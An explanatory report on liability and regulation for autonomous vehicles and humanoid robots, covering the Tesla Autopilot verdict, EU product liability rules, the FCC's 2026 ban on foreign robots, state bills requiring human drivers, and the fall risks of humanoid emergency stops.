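An engineer can often find the instruction that made a conventionally programmed machine move. A robot that learned from data may have millions of numerical settings that nobody wrote by hand, none of which is a rule about customers standing behind it. Even if an expert can reproduce the movement that injured a customer, the customer still has to show that a more careful company would have prevented it.

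*Liability for robots I* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) calls some robot accidents "design limitations". A self-driving car's software may lack the information that one stretch of road is unusually slippery, or that teenagers race on a certain street. The paper argues that the maker would not be liable under ordinary product law for leaving out such facts, even though more research or sharing information between cars might have prevented the accident. It also cites Andreas Matthias, who described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that if a machine changes its own rules while in use, nobody has enough control over it to be fairly held responsible.

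Shared control makes it even harder to establish who was at fault. A shop worker may have given the robot a bad instruction, or the robot may have misread a good one, and the maker usually holds the records that would show which happened.

Courts settled a similar question about aircraft autopilots decades ago by making airlines pay. Guerra and colleagues explain that manufacturers still mostly avoid liability. Federal approval of an autopilot makes it hard to argue that its maker should have foreseen a remaining risk, and pilots have a duty to take over if the autopilot becomes unsafe. This works tolerably well for airlines because they have trained crews and plenty of insurance, which a shopkeeper with one humanoid robot lacks.

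Casey thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to prove fault. He argues that courts can infer carelessness from the circumstances, as they have long done, without finding a faulty line of code. This doctrine is called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic English case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. The victim could not say what the workers had done wrong, but the court inferred carelessness because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses when people are careful. Casey argues that robots make this inference easier because they keep detailed records of what they sensed and did.

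The first negligence suit over a self-driving car arose from a collision in San Francisco in December 2017. A Cruise car traveling at 12 miles an hour began to change lanes, then returned to its original lane because a minivan ahead had slowed. The car clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap, and he fell and injured his shoulder. The police blamed Nilsson for trying to pass when it was unsafe. He sued General Motors the next month, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently.

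A court could use the car's logs to establish where the motorcycle was when the car turned back and whether the sensors had detected it. It could then compare the maneuver with what a careful driver would have done, without examining the software. The argument is persuasive for driving, where courts have a century of experience in judging careful behavior. It would be harder to apply to the humanoid in the shop, since there is no agreed idea of how a careful robot moves in a crowded aisle. No court ruled on the argument in Nilsson's case, because the parties settled in 2018.

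### The verdict against Tesla

A car's logs help a victim only if the victim can get them. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

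Moments after the crash, the car uploaded a record of what its cameras had detected to Tesla's servers and marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the plaintiffs spent years trying to get this record from Tesla, which said it didn't have it. In October 2024, a hacker working with the plaintiffs found it on a copy of the car's computer. Tesla later acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay the cost of recovering it.

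The record showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Both sides relied on a video made from this data. Tesla's lawyer said it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Casey is right that such records can replace a search through the code, but the jury still had to decide what the car should have done.

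Tesla's main defense was that McGee alone was to blame. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a similar defense had succeeded in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. The Florida victims, however, were bystanders. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Bloom let the case go to a jury partly because McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also thought drivers might struggle to find the Autopilot warnings in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen.

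In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026). The first two figures are Tesla's share, so the jury must have put the total loss at about $129 million. Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have limited Autopilot to suitable roads, watched the driver with a camera and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The verdict showed that a carmaker could have to pay damages for not following the NTSB's 2017 advice on suitable roads and driver monitoring, which the federal regulator had not made compulsory. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had already strengthened its driver warnings in the 2023 recall.

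Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups, argues that ordinary buyers in 2019 didn't expect any of the three features. It also warns that companies will abandon new safety technology if adding one feature lets a jury punish them for leaving out others.

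The Chamber has a good point that cars designed to brake for objects outside the lane could brake for imaginary hazards and be hit from behind. Its argument about buyers' expectations is weaker, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, a system that watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways, since 2017.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Applying that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation would cut the total to about $170 million. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make such systems stalled in a state Senate committee in March 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as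 pending.

Whether $200 million in punitive damages is excessive depends partly on how often Tesla pays when it should. With that award, Tesla would owe 5.7 times its share of the harm. By the logic of the sensor example, that would be about right if Tesla expected to pay in only 18 percent of the cases in which it should. By August 2025, it had won two trials and settled at least four other cases. Outsiders can't work out the true percentage because settlements are secret.

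### Making the maker pay for what is left

In a companion paper, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule they call "manufacturer residual liability". A careless operator or victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the maker pays, even if the robot had no defect:

| | Victim careful | Victim careless |
|---|---|---|
| Operator careful | Maker pays | Victim bears the loss |
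| Operator careless | Operator pays | Operator, victim or both, depending on the version |

A court can judge whether the shop's staff ignored an alert, but it can hardly judge whether the maker should have spent another million dollars on research. The maker has better information for that decision than a court does, and it has a reason to decide well if it has to pay for the remaining injuries.

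In their model, the total cost to society is:

(*wz*/*r*) × *p*(*x*, *y*) × *L* + *wx* + *zy* + *r*

The operator uses the robot an amount *w* and takes care *x*, while *z* and *y* are the same quantities for the victim. An accident costs *L*, and its probability *p* falls as either person takes more care. The maker spends *r* on research. Nothing multiplies the final *r*, because the company pays for research once and every robot benefits. The best level of research is where one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of harm:

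(*wz*/*r*²) × *pL* = 1, so *r* = √(*wzpL*)

For example, suppose $1 million of research would leave $4 million of expected harm, for a total of $5 million. Spending $2 million would halve the harm and lower the total to $4 million, the lowest possible. Spending $4 million would raise the total back to $5 million. A maker who pays for all the harm would choose to spend $2 million. One who expects to pay for half would spend only about $1.4 million and leave $2.8 million of harm.

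Under this rule, careful operators owe nothing after an accident, so they have no reason to limit how much they use their robots. Guerra and colleagues suggest that makers could record each robot's use and charge a fee, such as a charge per mile, to cover the expected cost of accidents. They acknowledge that this solution is imperfect, since bystanders have no contract with the maker and pay no fee. They still prefer it to the economist Steven Shavell's proposal that damages go to the state, which would leave victims little reason to sue.

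No country has tried the rule. The model assumes competitive markets and a maker that can pay damages, but a start-up with $5 million in assets can't lose more than that, however many people its robots injure. The 1838 steamboat law had the same weakness. Governments could require insurance, or make companies share large losses, as American reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act.

The rule's treatment of careless operators is a bigger problem. McGee was plainly careless, so under this rule alone he would have paid for the whole loss and Tesla for none of it. In the model, the threat of liability makes operators careful, but the Tempe crash showed that supervisors lapse anyway, and a maker that owes nothing when they do has little reason to design for such lapses. The rule therefore seems poorly suited to driver assistance. It makes more sense for a fully autonomous robot, because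 there would be no operator to blame and the maker would pay unless the victim had been careless.

The rule would, however, give the maker a reason to install good recorders and keep the data as evidence, because it could avoid paying only by proving that someone else was careless. In the Florida case, the missing record mainly hurt the plaintiffs until the hacker found it.

### New law in Europe and proposals for China

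In 2017, the European Parliament called for a comprehensive law on robots. One of its ideas was "electronic personhood", which could have let a robot hold money or insurance to compensate victims. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) describes the EU's response as piecemeal, with an AI Act and new machinery rules that apply fully from 2027.

The main change is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985. EU countries must apply it to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The directive counts software as a product. A maker can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale if they come from an update it supplied, a safety update it failed to provide, or the robot's ability to keep learning while the maker still controls it.

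The rules on evidence may matter more to an injured person:

- If the victim has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
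- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was likely to have caused the injury.

The maker can rebut all these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defense. Lawyers will probably dispute this defense when a robot has learned something unexpected. The disclosure rule would have greatly helped the Florida plaintiffs, who had to go to a hacker for evidence.

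The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims with negligence claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A customer in Europe injured by a shop's robot therefore gets new help proving her case if she sues the robot's maker, but has to rely on national law if she sues the shop for carelessness.

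Chinese accident law still relies heavily on fault, although it is stricter with drivers who hit pedestrians. One academic proposal for humanoids would make them carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box, and have makers regularly file information about their algorithms with regulators. Independent experts would examine the software after an accident. The proposal places most of the burden on the manufacturer, as the party that can prevent accidents most cheaply. (It also suggests that some victims might feel better if they could damage the robot that hurt them.)

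Its test for faulty software is less demanding. The software would not count as faulty if a reasonable person in the robot's place could not have avoided the accident. A person carrying a crate might not notice a customer standing behind them, so under this test the maker could leave out the $400 sensor and owe nothing. A robot that can look in every direction at once should have to meet a higher standard than a person. Companies that met certain technical standards could also have a full or partial defense. Casey opposes blanket protection for robots that reach a safety threshold.

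### Whether liability makes machines safer

No study has isolated the effect of liability on robot injuries. Some of the closest evidence comes from American workplaces in the early twentieth century, when states replaced negligence suits with workers' compensation. In 1976, the economist James Chelius found that fatal accidents had declined after the change. In 1987, Price Fishback found that they had increased in coal mines. Miners worked with little supervision and may have taken more risks once they were sure of compensation, and mine owners found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to prevent them.

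Fishback's explanation fits the small-aircraft study, in which accidents fell after Congress limited lawsuits. But miners and pilots control much of their own risk, while a customer with her back to a robot controls very little, so holding the manufacturer liable is unlikely to make her less careful.

Liability can also affect whether companies develop new products. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore reported in 1993 that American manufacturers with higher liability costs generally did more to develop new products, but the relationship reversed when those costs became very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later studied medical implants. Around 1990, patients whose implants had failed sued the companies that supplied the plastics, and several suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. New patents for implants then fell sharply compared with other medical devices. Congress protected the suppliers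 in 1998.

The implant case partly supports the Chamber's warning about withdrawal. But the suppliers earned very little from each implant and could still be sued for the whole injury. Companies that sell motors or chips to humanoid makers might be in a similar position and decide the business isn't worth the risk. Tesla designed Autopilot itself and used it to sell cars, so it had much more to lose by withdrawing it.

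Secrecy is harder to study because the documents are confidential, but in one well-documented case, lawsuits both exposed a defect and helped to hide it. Some General Motors cars had a faulty ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the air bags while the car was moving. In 2013, an engineer working for the parents of Brooke Melton, who had died in one of these cars, discovered that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number, which federal regulators had missed. General Motors settled with the family confidentially that September and did not begin the recall until the following February. Its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

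Angulo and the Benavides family say they turned down a confidential offer from Tesla because they wanted the public to know what had happened. Most families can't afford that risk. The next big Autopilot trial was to be about the death of a 15-year-old boy in California, but Tesla settled the month after the Florida verdict. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not recover such a record today.

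A large verdict can give a company a reason to withhold its data, unless the law penalizes it for failing to produce them. The federal crash-reporting order also limits withholding, because it applies whether or not a carmaker later settles with the victims. No comparable order covers a humanoid that injures a customer in a shop.

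## Bans on foreign robots and rules that protect human drivers

On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) imposed the broadest American restriction on mobile robots, closing the US market to new models of foreign-made humanoids, four-legged robots and most other ground robots. Its stated reasons were hacking and dependence on foreign suppliers, not injuries. State bills that would require a human driver in automated trucks and taxis refer to accidents more often, but their main backers have been drivers' unions.

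### How a radio regulator came to ban robots

Nearly every device that emits radio signals needs FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. The FCC cannot authorize new models of anything on its Covered List, which names equipment judged a security risk. National security agencies make that judgment, and the FCC must follow it, according to an agency fact sheet (FCC, 2026). A group of agencies convened by the White House sent its determination on robots on July 27, and the FCC added robots to the list the next day.

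The list began in 2021 with named companies such as Huawei. The robot entry applies to every foreign producer, including those in allied countries. The law firm Steptoe quotes the definition, under which a covered robot has to:

- be able to move or navigate on the ground;
- work at a distance from its human operator, following commands or its own sensors;
- weigh more than 4.4 pounds, including any docking station;
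- contain a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

The rule covers warehouse robots, sidewalk delivery robots and many robot vacuums. It excludes cars, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms, although fixed arms have a long record of killing workers. It also would not cover a 300-pound robot without a network connection, even if the robot were dangerous to stand beside.

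A robot counts as foreign unless it passes a test from the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing. The maker must build it in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65 percent of its total component cost, rising to 75 percent in 2029. If the parts of an American-built humanoid cost $10,000, its foreign motors, batteries and sensors must cost less than $3,500 in total today, and less than $2,500 from 2029. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out that parts from allies count as foreign, but the test ignores where engineers designed the robot or wrote its software.

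A foreign maker can ask the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, for a "conditional approval". It has to apply by January 1, 2028, and disclose its owners, suppliers and the origin of every component. It must also submit a plan with dates for manufacturing in the United States, including how many people it will hire and how much factory space it will add. The department can withdraw the approval and bar a company that breaks its commitments from applying again.

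The FCC granted the first conditional approvals on September 9, 2026, for four robot lawn mowers made by the Swedish company Husqvarna, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*. In August, the FCC had revised its definition of power inverters, which it had listed on the same day as robots, but it did not change its definition of robots.

### The drone ban that came first

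The FCC had used the same approach seven months earlier, on December 22, 2025, when it listed all foreign-made drones and their critical components. Mondaq reports that the determination cited upcoming mass gatherings such as the 2026 World Cup. Congress had started the process a year before by ordering a security review of two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel. If no agency finished the review within a year, the two companies' products would go on the list automatically. The agencies went further and covered every foreign producer.

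In January 2025 a drone hit a firefighting plane over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, tore a hole in its wing and put it out of service for several days. The accident attracted wide attention, but it can't have led to the law ordering the review, which President Biden had signed in December 2024. A ban based on where a drone was made would also do little to stop people from flying American drones near a fire.

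The drone entry has changed often. In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones on a list the Pentagon had already cleared and drones that passed the Buy American test, as Goodwin's *FCC Updates Covered List Based On DoW National Security Determination* (2026) describes. In July the FCC extended both exemptions to January 1, 2028, and proposed to stop sales of some foreign "military-grade" drones that it had already authorized. The law firm Pillsbury sees that proposal as evidence that the FCC is willing to revisit old authorizations, so makers of robots already on sale have some reason to worry about their own authorizations.

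### The flaws in Unitree's robots

No fall, collision or injury appears among the security incidents that K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists from the robot determination. All three were flaws that could give an outsider access to a robot:

| When reported | Machines | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Four-legged robots | Watch through the cameras and take full control, through what may have been a preinstalled backdoor |
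| September 2025 | Robots reportedly made by Unitree, a Chinese company | Take over a robot and use it to look for others nearby |
| Early 2026 | Thousands of home robots, reportedly up to 7,000 | See and hear inside people's homes and view maps of the rooms |

The September flaw was in how Unitree's robots used Bluetooth to receive the name and password of their owner's Wi-Fi network. The robots encrypted these messages, but they all used the same keys, which researchers had published. Anyone within Bluetooth range could pose as the owner and send a command disguised as a network name, which the robot would run with full control of its computer. Since an infected robot could do the same to nearby robots, the researchers warned that an attack could spread from robot to robot without an internet connection.

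The home-robot case appears to involve DJI's Romo vacuum. A hobbyist who wanted to steer his own with a game controller found that he could access thousands of other people's vacuums. He reported the problem, and DJI said it had fixed it. Nobody is publicly known to have used any of the three flaws to make a robot hurt someone.

An attacker who controls a humanoid robot could in principle make it push a person down the stairs, which is impossible with a hacked router. The determination is therefore partly about physical safety, but it focuses on danger from hostile people and contains little about robots that lose their balance.

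### Is it a security rule or a trade barrier?

Supporters argue that inspecting a robot before sale isn't enough, because its maker can later send it a malicious software update. They think a restriction based on origin makes sense if a government doesn't trust the country that has power over the maker. They also want to act early. The FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of endorsements, includes one from Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who says the FCC was right to act before dependencies on these machines become "deeply embedded in critical infrastructure." The lock-in at issue here is the difficulty of replacing robots already in use, rather than of changing established rules.

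RTHK (2026) reported that Beijing accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies. Some American supporters of the ban are fairly open about its commercial benefits. Evan Beard, who runs the robot maker Standard Bots, said in the same collection that subsidized foreign robots would not be allowed to dominate the American market "as they did solar." The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the ban, calls it primarily a security measure but also industrial policy, and says it results in "a protected commercial market."

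The rule's details favor the commercial reading. An American robot with the same flaw as Unitree's would face no restriction, while a secure German robot would need a waiver. To get one, its maker would have to promise to build factories as well as prove that the robot is secure. This rule would also allow a robot assembled in Ohio mostly from American parts, even if a company in Beijing wrote its software. By contrast, the Commerce Department's rule on connected cars targets links to China and Russia, whatever country the car comes from.

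The test makes more sense if the main worry is supply. If China cut off exports in a crisis, an American factory would need domestic motors and batteries, and the Buy American test measures that reasonably well. But a worry about Chinese supply doesn't explain why the test should count Japanese or German motors as foreign. The listing may be a sincere response to a real threat, but it also shields American manufacturers, which makes it a protectionist ban in the sense used here.

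The FCC's restriction on foreign robots will probably also become harder to repeal. Domestic robot makers, their investors, and companies that build American factories to win an approval will all have spent money expecting rivals to be kept out. Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot and the humanoid Atlas, praised the FCC for supporting the domestic industry.

### Two bills called the GUARD Act

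In 2026 Congress was considering two robot bills with the same short name. One of them, the Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act, would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries, including China. The House passed it on July 22 as part of its annual defense bill, according to Cleary Gottlieb. The act would fill a gap left by the FCC's listing, which does not apply to federal purchases.

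The Guarding the U.S. Against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act is aimed at the wider market. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that Republicans John Moolenaar and Jay Obernolte and Democrat Jennifer McClellan had introduced it to block imports of Chinese robots. The bill would require national security agencies to begin reviewing humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other countries. At a House subcommittee hearing on July 22, Robbins (2026), president of the drone and robot trade group AUVSI, urged Congress to pass it and asked for a national robotics commission and public investment in the industry.

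Six days later the FCC went further than this second bill by listing robots from every foreign country without reviewing them one by one. Congress could still write the restriction into law, which would make it harder for a later administration to remove. Like the pending self-driving bills, both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends unless they become law.

### What the ban does for physical safety

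The listing doesn't limit a robot's speed or force, or require it to stop before hitting someone or stay upright after a push. Steptoe's summary of the requirements for approval applications includes the nationality of board members and a list of single-source suppliers, but no injury record or crash test.

The listing's most direct effect on safety would have been to block security patches for the foreign robots already in American homes. Under FCC rules that took effect in December 2025, makers can't modify equipment on the Covered List, even models authorized earlier. On the day of the listing, the FCC waived the rule for software updates that reduce harm to consumers. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) says the waiver will last until at least January 1, 2029, and covers updates that keep a robot working properly. A correction to a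 humanoid's balance software would probably qualify. But many robots bought in 2026 will still be in use when the waiver could end.

The waiver does not cover hardware changes. If a robot's knee joint tends to fail, the maker may need separate permission to sell the same model with a stronger joint. The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* reports that in October 2026, almost three months after the listing, the FCC granted its first waiver for hardware changes to an already authorized robot. This was probably the waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots that TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* described the same week.

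Stores can keep selling models authorized before July 28, including any with the flaws the determination cites, but foreign makers can't introduce improved models without approval. Makers of a new kind of machine usually fix many faults in the second or third version, so owners could be left with older, less safe robots, as happened with small aircraft. The ban will improve safety if buyers switch to a safer American robot. If they do without a robot, the effect on safety depends on who does the job instead.

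The FCC has also proposed letting a company import only 40 unapproved foreign robots for research, down from 4,000. Independent researchers found the Unitree flaws by taking the robots' software apart, and the lower limit could make new models harder to study.

### When agencies had to replace Chinese drones

Drones provide the best evidence so far of how such a ban affects users. After DJI was listed, Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60 to 70 percent from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. But some public agencies had to give up Chinese drones years earlier, and their experience is more informative about safety.

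In January 2020 the US Interior Department grounded about 800 drones for all but emergency use. Nearly all of them were made in China or contained Chinese parts. Some of its crews had used drones to drop small incendiary balls that start controlled burns, which remove dry brush before a wildfire can reach it. Without drones, crews had to drop the balls from a helicopter flying low over the fire. In 2019 a helicopter crashed during such a burn in Texas, killing a Forest Service employee. In an internal memo that the Financial Times reported on in 2020, Interior officials warned that blocking purchases of these drones transferred risk to firefighters. They expected to carry out only 28 percent of the drone-lit burns that would otherwise have been possible.

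In April 2023, Florida made police and fire departments stop using Chinese drones. At a state Senate hearing that spring, an Orlando police sergeant said that five of his department's drones from approved makers had failed in a year and a half, compared with no DJI failures in five years. The legislature later set aside $25 million to help agencies buy replacements.

These accounts come from people who liked their old drones, and five failures in one department don't establish a failure rate. Nobody seems to have counted injuries before and after either ban. The Interior case is still persuasive because flying in a crewed aircraft is plainly more dangerous than operating a drone. Restricting robots that inspect burning buildings or suspicious packages could similarly put people in more danger. The 2026 listing is less restrictive, since agencies can keep the robots they have and continue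 buying older models.

### Bills that would require a human driver

The robot listing shields manufacturers. Several states have considered rules that would shield drivers by keeping a person in vehicles that can drive themselves:

| State | Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2023 | A trained human in automated vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds | Legislature passed it; governor vetoed it |
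| California, 2024 | Nearly the same bill | Vetoed again |
| California, 2025 | A human in automated vehicles that deliver goods to homes and businesses | Did not become law that year |
| Kentucky, 2024 | A licensed driver in the heaviest automated trucks until July 31, 2026 | Became law over the governor's veto |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | A human in every automated vehicle | Had not passed by the end of the year |
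| New York, 2026 | Governor's proposal to allow some robotaxis outside New York City | Withdrawn in February |

The Teamsters and the state's labor federation were the main force behind the California bills. Supporters of the 2023 bill, which covered heavy trucks, pointed to San Francisco robotaxis that had blocked fire engines. No heavy driverless truck had caused an accident in California, because the state did not allow companies to test them. Governor Gavin Newsom said the Department of Motor Vehicles already had enough authority, and his economic development office warned that the bill would drive companies out of the state.

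The Cruise accident in San Francisco came ten days after that veto. The legislature passed almost the same truck bill in 2024, and Newsom vetoed it again. This is close to a natural test of whether a famous accident could get a ready proposal with plenty of votes signed into law, and it did not. The accident may have had less effect because it involved a taxi rather than a truck, or because the department had already shown it could act by suspending Cruise. In April 2026 the department approved rules that let companies begin testing heavy automated trucks in stages, starting with a driver on board.

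The best-known failure of an automated truck in those years happened in April 2022, when a TuSimple truck suddenly veered left on a highway near Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. Its computer had carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old. The safety driver grabbed the wheel, and nobody was badly hurt. Both supporters and opponents of requiring human drivers can cite this crash, because the driver may have prevented something worse but couldn't keep the truck off the barrier, and TuSimple blamed human error for the way the crew had switched the system on.

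In 2025, Boston city councilors proposed requiring a human operator in self-driving cars. Massachusetts had no driverless service at the time, and there was no local accident to cite. Waymo had only begun mapping Boston's streets, with people at the wheel. Teamsters and ride-hailing drivers spoke in favor of the requirement, largely because they feared for their jobs.

A 1971 New York state law already requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, so the state hardly needs a new bill to protect human drivers. Like the Red Flag Act when gasoline cars arrived, the law applies to machines its drafters never considered. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed an exception for robotaxis outside New York City but dropped it for lack of support in the legislature. Taxi drivers' groups had opposed her plan, and they didn't have to win a vote because the 1971 law stays in force unless somebody changes it.

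In October 2025 a Waymo in San Francisco killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a corner shop and was well known in the Mission District. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, responded with a resolution asking the state to let each county's voters decide whether to allow driverless cars, though the resolution could not change state law. Human drivers kill large numbers of cats without any political response, so the size of the risk does little to explain the attention KitKat's death received.

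A human in the vehicle may or may not make it safer, depending on what the person does. An attendant can help after a crash, put out warning signs or talk to the police. Watching the road for hours while a computer drives is much harder, as the Tempe crash showed. Requiring a human on board also removes most of the savings that make automation worth buying, so the rule could mainly keep the vehicles off the road.

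For robotaxis, that would probably lead to more injuries. If Waymo's injury crash rate is 82 percent below that of human drivers, and people drove four fifths of the same miles, they would have about 4.4 times as many injury crashes as Waymo (0.8 ÷ 0.18). Injuries would still rise even if Waymo's figure were off by a good deal.

There is no comparable evidence for trucks. Aurora, the first company to run heavy driverless trucks commercially on American highways, had covered only about 100,000 driverless miles by October 2025, far too few to estimate a death rate. A temporary requirement for a human driver is easier to defend when there is so little evidence, and Kentucky wrote an end date into its law. The California bills of 2023 and 2024 had no automatic end date. They called for a safety report after several years of testing. The legislature would then have had to decide whether to drop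 the requirement, with the Teamsters arguing against it.

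## Humanoid robots: accidents so far and the rules being prepared

Most of the humanoid accidents that had made the news by early December 2026 happened at shows in China and caused minor injuries. A worse one could have gone unnoticed, just as US government researchers missed Robert Williams's death. Standards committees and ministries are writing technical rules for walking robots. If they finish before a humanoid kills someone on video, lawmakers will be able to adopt those rules instead of a ban.

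### Kicks at shows and a lawsuit against Figure

A video that spread in June 2026 showed a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in northwestern China. A kindergarten boy leaned in close, and the robot's spinning kick hit him in the stomach. He reportedly escaped serious injury. Chinese media identified the robot as Unitree's G1, according to Lim (2026) in the Asia Business Daily article *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*.

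It is less clear who or what was controlling the robot. The parents alleged that staff were operating it and offered no help afterwards, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) by RT en Español, a Russian state broadcaster. Engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended", according to Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because a robot can perform a programmed kick correctly without detecting that a child has moved into range. In that case, the organizers would have made the same mistake as a factory that runs a robot arm without a fence, and a barrier a few meters from the robot would probably have prevented the injury.

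Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons and cites experts who think this could damage a young child's internal organs. But the international limits for robots that work beside people allow a brief blow of 220 newtons to an adult's abdomen. Either the reported figure is too low, or limits based on tests with adult volunteers are a poor guide to what injures a small child.

Lim also mentions a G1 that injured a child with its arm while dancing at a festival in Shanxi Province in March, and a robot that left its track at a sports event and ran into a spectator. In September, at another demonstration in China, a humanoid kicked the remote control out of a developer's hand. *KI-Roboter kickt Fernsteuerung aus Hand von Entwickler* (2026), in the Austrian newspaper Heute, called this an attack, though a badly timed movement would look the same. The kick matters because the remote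 is often the quickest way to stop such a robot.

The most serious allegations come from Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, who sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him that September, days after he raised safety concerns. According to his complaint, he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also accuses executives of gutting a safety plan they had shown to investors, who last valued Figure at $39 billion, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Figure denies the allegations and says it fired him for poor performance.

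These are still allegations, but they concern the kind of information that a regulator would want and a company has little reason to publish. A federal order requires car crashes to be reported, but no similar order requires humanoid makers to report near misses in their own laboratories.

### Why an emergency stop can make a humanoid fall

A fixed robot arm is bolted to the floor, and when someone presses its emergency stop, brakes lock its joints and hold it in place. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors correct its balance many times a second, so it falls if the power goes off.

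A rough calculation shows how dangerous the fall could be. Treat the robot as a rigid, uniform pole of mass *m* and height *h* that tips over about its feet. Its center of mass drops by *h*/2, so gravity supplies *mgh*/2 of energy. If all of that goes into turning the pole at a rate *ω*, the speed *v* of the robot's head as it reaches the floor is:

½ × (*mh*²/3) × *ω*² = *mgh*/2, so *v* = *ωh* = √(3*gh*)

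When a robot 1.7 meters tall falls over, its head hits the floor at about 7 meters per second, or 16 miles an hour. If the robot weighs 60 kilograms, the fall releases about 500 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from five meters. Starting from a slight lean, the fall takes between one and two seconds, so a toddler standing next to the robot would have little chance of getting out of the way. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, which would soften the blow. A robot of the same height but half the weight would release half the energy, though its head would move just as fast.

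Machine designers already distinguish between an emergency stop that cuts the power at once and one that first brings the machine to a controlled halt. For a humanoid, the options look roughly like this:

| What the robot does | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts power at once | Nothing | Falls in whatever direction it was leaning |
| Stands still but keeps balancing | Sensors, computer, motors and battery | A faulty robot keeps its power |
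| Sits or kneels, then cuts power | The same parts, for a few seconds | Fails halfway, or sits on someone |
| Lets its joints sink against resistance | Brakes or motor resistance in the joints | Falls more slowly, but can still tip over |

Having the robot sit down before its power is cut is usually better than cutting the power immediately, but how much better depends on how often sitting fails. Suppose people press the stop button 1,000 times, and in 300 cases somebody is within falling distance. If one in ten of those falls injures someone, cutting the power immediately causes 30 injuries. If the robot tries to sit instead, fails 2 percent of the time, and injures someone in half of those failures, it causes 10 injuries. With these invented figures, sitting is safer as long as it fails less than 6 percent of the time.

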